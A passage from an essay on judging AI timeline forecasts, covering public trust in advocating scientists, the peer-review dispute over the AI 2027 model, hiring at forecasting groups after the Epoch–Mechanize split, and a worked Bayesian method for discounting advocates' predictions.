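One of the researchers listed several limits of the study in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. None of the posts was openly partisan, and participants rated all of them as more scientific than political. Dr Wilson was also an older white man, and the public may accept more advocacy from him than from other scientists. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything. The climate scientist Simon Donner, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), warned colleagues not to treat the result as a "green light".

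If the result carries over to AI, forecasters lose little trust by disclosing their views. But the experiment didn't test whether the scientist deserved the trust he received. People who trusted Dr Wilson equally whether or not he advocated a policy were making no allowance for his policy views. Disclosure therefore lets readers correct for a forecaster's views but doesn't ensure that they will.

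### Outside review and the argument over AI 2027

titotal's critique of the AI 2027 timelines model in June 2025 set off an argument about peer review. The economist Tyler Cowen recommended the critique in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), and saw it as support for his view that warnings of AI doom need formal models and traditional peer review. Defenders of AI 2027 replied that this was peer review. The group had published its code, a physicist had found faults in it, and the group had corrected some of them.

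People who favour journals answered that it matters when work is reviewed and who picks the reviewers. A journal's editor picks reviewers who are independent of the authors, and the authors have to satisfy them before anyone else reads the work. The AI 2027 team had comments from over 100 people but was free to ignore them. Most people who saw the scenario never read the critique, and many would have taken the long technical appendices as a sign that somebody had checked them. titotal looked closely at the model only after a video about the scenario had millions of views. Public criticism therefore tends to come late and to focus on work that is already famous.

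Few people can do this kind of review. In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, dynomight remembered people praising the scenario, then turning against it after the critique and demanding peer review. Dynomight declined to judge the technical dispute because forming a worthwhile opinion would have taken at least a couple of weeks.

Journal review would probably have caught some of the model's faults, such as treating the 10% shortening of each doubling as certain, but it is too slow for the forecast dates. The AI Futures Project published its November forecast five days after METR's report and warned that the modelling might contain errors. A journal might have needed months to review it, and by then the forecast would have been out of date. Methods change slowly, so it makes more sense to send the method to a journal and open each new date to quick public criticism. The project moved towards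 this by paying titotal for finding mistakes.

In an adversarial collaboration, an advocate and a sceptic write the questions together, so criticism is part of the process from the start and neither side can choose definitions that suit it. This doesn't guarantee agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the two sides finished almost as far apart as they began.

### Whom forecasting groups should hire

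Another way to influence a group's forecasts is to choose who makes them. After three researchers left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, Leong wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that organisations which forecast or evaluate AI should be more careful about whom they hire. He agreed that they need people with different views to counter bias, but he thought this works only if people who worry less about AI don't use what they learn there to profit from speeding it up. He also expected funders to become more reluctant to support Epoch.

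Yarrow Bouchard replied that a group that hires only people committed to short timelines will produce forecasts that reflect the views it hired for. In her view, it can either accept that some staff will leave and do things the funders dislike, or hire by belief and get biased forecasts. David Mathers pointed out that some people expect AGI to arrive late and still don't want to speed it up, so an organisation could screen for attitudes to risk without screening for beliefs about timelines.

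In the invented population from earlier, an organisation that screened by date, hiring only people with medians before 2035, would publish a date about ten years earlier than the population's, even if all its staff were honest. Mathers' version would reduce this problem but not remove it, because people who are more worried also tend to give earlier dates.

Someone also proposed hiring people regardless of when they expect AGI and restricting what they do afterwards, much as journalists agree not to take money from the people they cover. Bouchard thought such contracts were probably illegal and that independent-minded people would refuse to sign them. Informal pressure strong enough to stop someone from founding a company will also put off applicants who disagree with the group.

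Money can distort views even without a hiring rule. One commenter worried that AI optimists can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic, while pessimists get fewer such offers. Epoch was not neutral before the split either. *aog's Shortform* describes its circle as sharing certain beliefs, including long timelines and optimism about controlling AI. A funder who wanted to balance the field would need to support groups with different leanings or pay people with opposing views to forecast together. Rules about confidential information and financial interests seem easier to defend than rules about beliefs, provided they apply equally to staff who leave for a start-up and staff who leave for a campaign.

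### How much to discount an advocate

Readers can't make a forecaster adopt any of these methods, but they can decide how much weight to give a statement. That weight should depend on how much more likely the forecaster is to make the statement if the evidence for early AGI is strong than if it is weak.

Take an advocate who would say "AGI by 2030" with probability 0.9 if the evidence were strong and 0.6 if it were weak. A neutral forecaster would say it with probability 0.7 if the evidence were strong and 0.1 if it were weak. A reader starts with a 20% probability that the evidence is strong. After hearing the advocate, it should be

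(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27

The same statement from the neutral forecaster would raise it to 64%. The table also includes a committed sceptic, who would say "by 2030" with probability 0.3 if the evidence were strong and 0.02 if it were weak. All these numbers are invented.

| Speaker | After "AGI by 2030" | After "not by 2030" |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 27% | 6% |
| Neutral forecaster | 64% | 8% |
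| Sceptic | 79% | 15% |

The advocate's "by 2030" is still some evidence. When the advocate says "not by 2030", the reader should lower the probability of AGI by 2030 further than if a neutral forecaster had said it, because the statement goes against what the advocate usually says. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates, and those changes deserved extra weight for this reason. The reverse applies to the sceptic. A familiar "not by 2030" from Gary Marcus should hardly change anyone's estimate, but a prediction from him that AGI would arrive by 2030 would deserve close attention.

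A reader can use this method without knowing why the advocate says "by 2030" so readily. The 0.6 could come from motivated reasoning, from exaggeration, or from advocacy attracting people who already sincerely expected AGI early. The discount is the same in each case, and applying it doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty.

Several advocates provide stronger evidence than one, but only if they reached their views separately. Three advocates who independently said "by 2030" would raise the reader's probability from 20% to 46%, still less than one neutral forecaster would. If all three had extrapolated the same METR chart, the right figure would be much closer to 27%, the probability after hearing one advocate.

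The discount should apply to the parts of an advocate's forecast that readers have to take on trust, such as the choice of 5 months instead of 3.5 for a doubling time or an impression of how capable an unreleased model is. It should not apply to evidence that readers can check for themselves. Someone who has read METR's data and understood the extrapolation learns little more from hearing that a campaigner believes it.

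The weak point is that readers have to supply the percentages themselves. Someone who opposes a slowdown can decide that campaigners would say "by 2030" whatever the evidence, and then none of their forecasts will change that person's mind. A reader can guard against this by writing down the percentages before the next forecast comes out, using the forecaster's past revisions as a guide. The reader can also do the same for a forecaster whose policy views they share.
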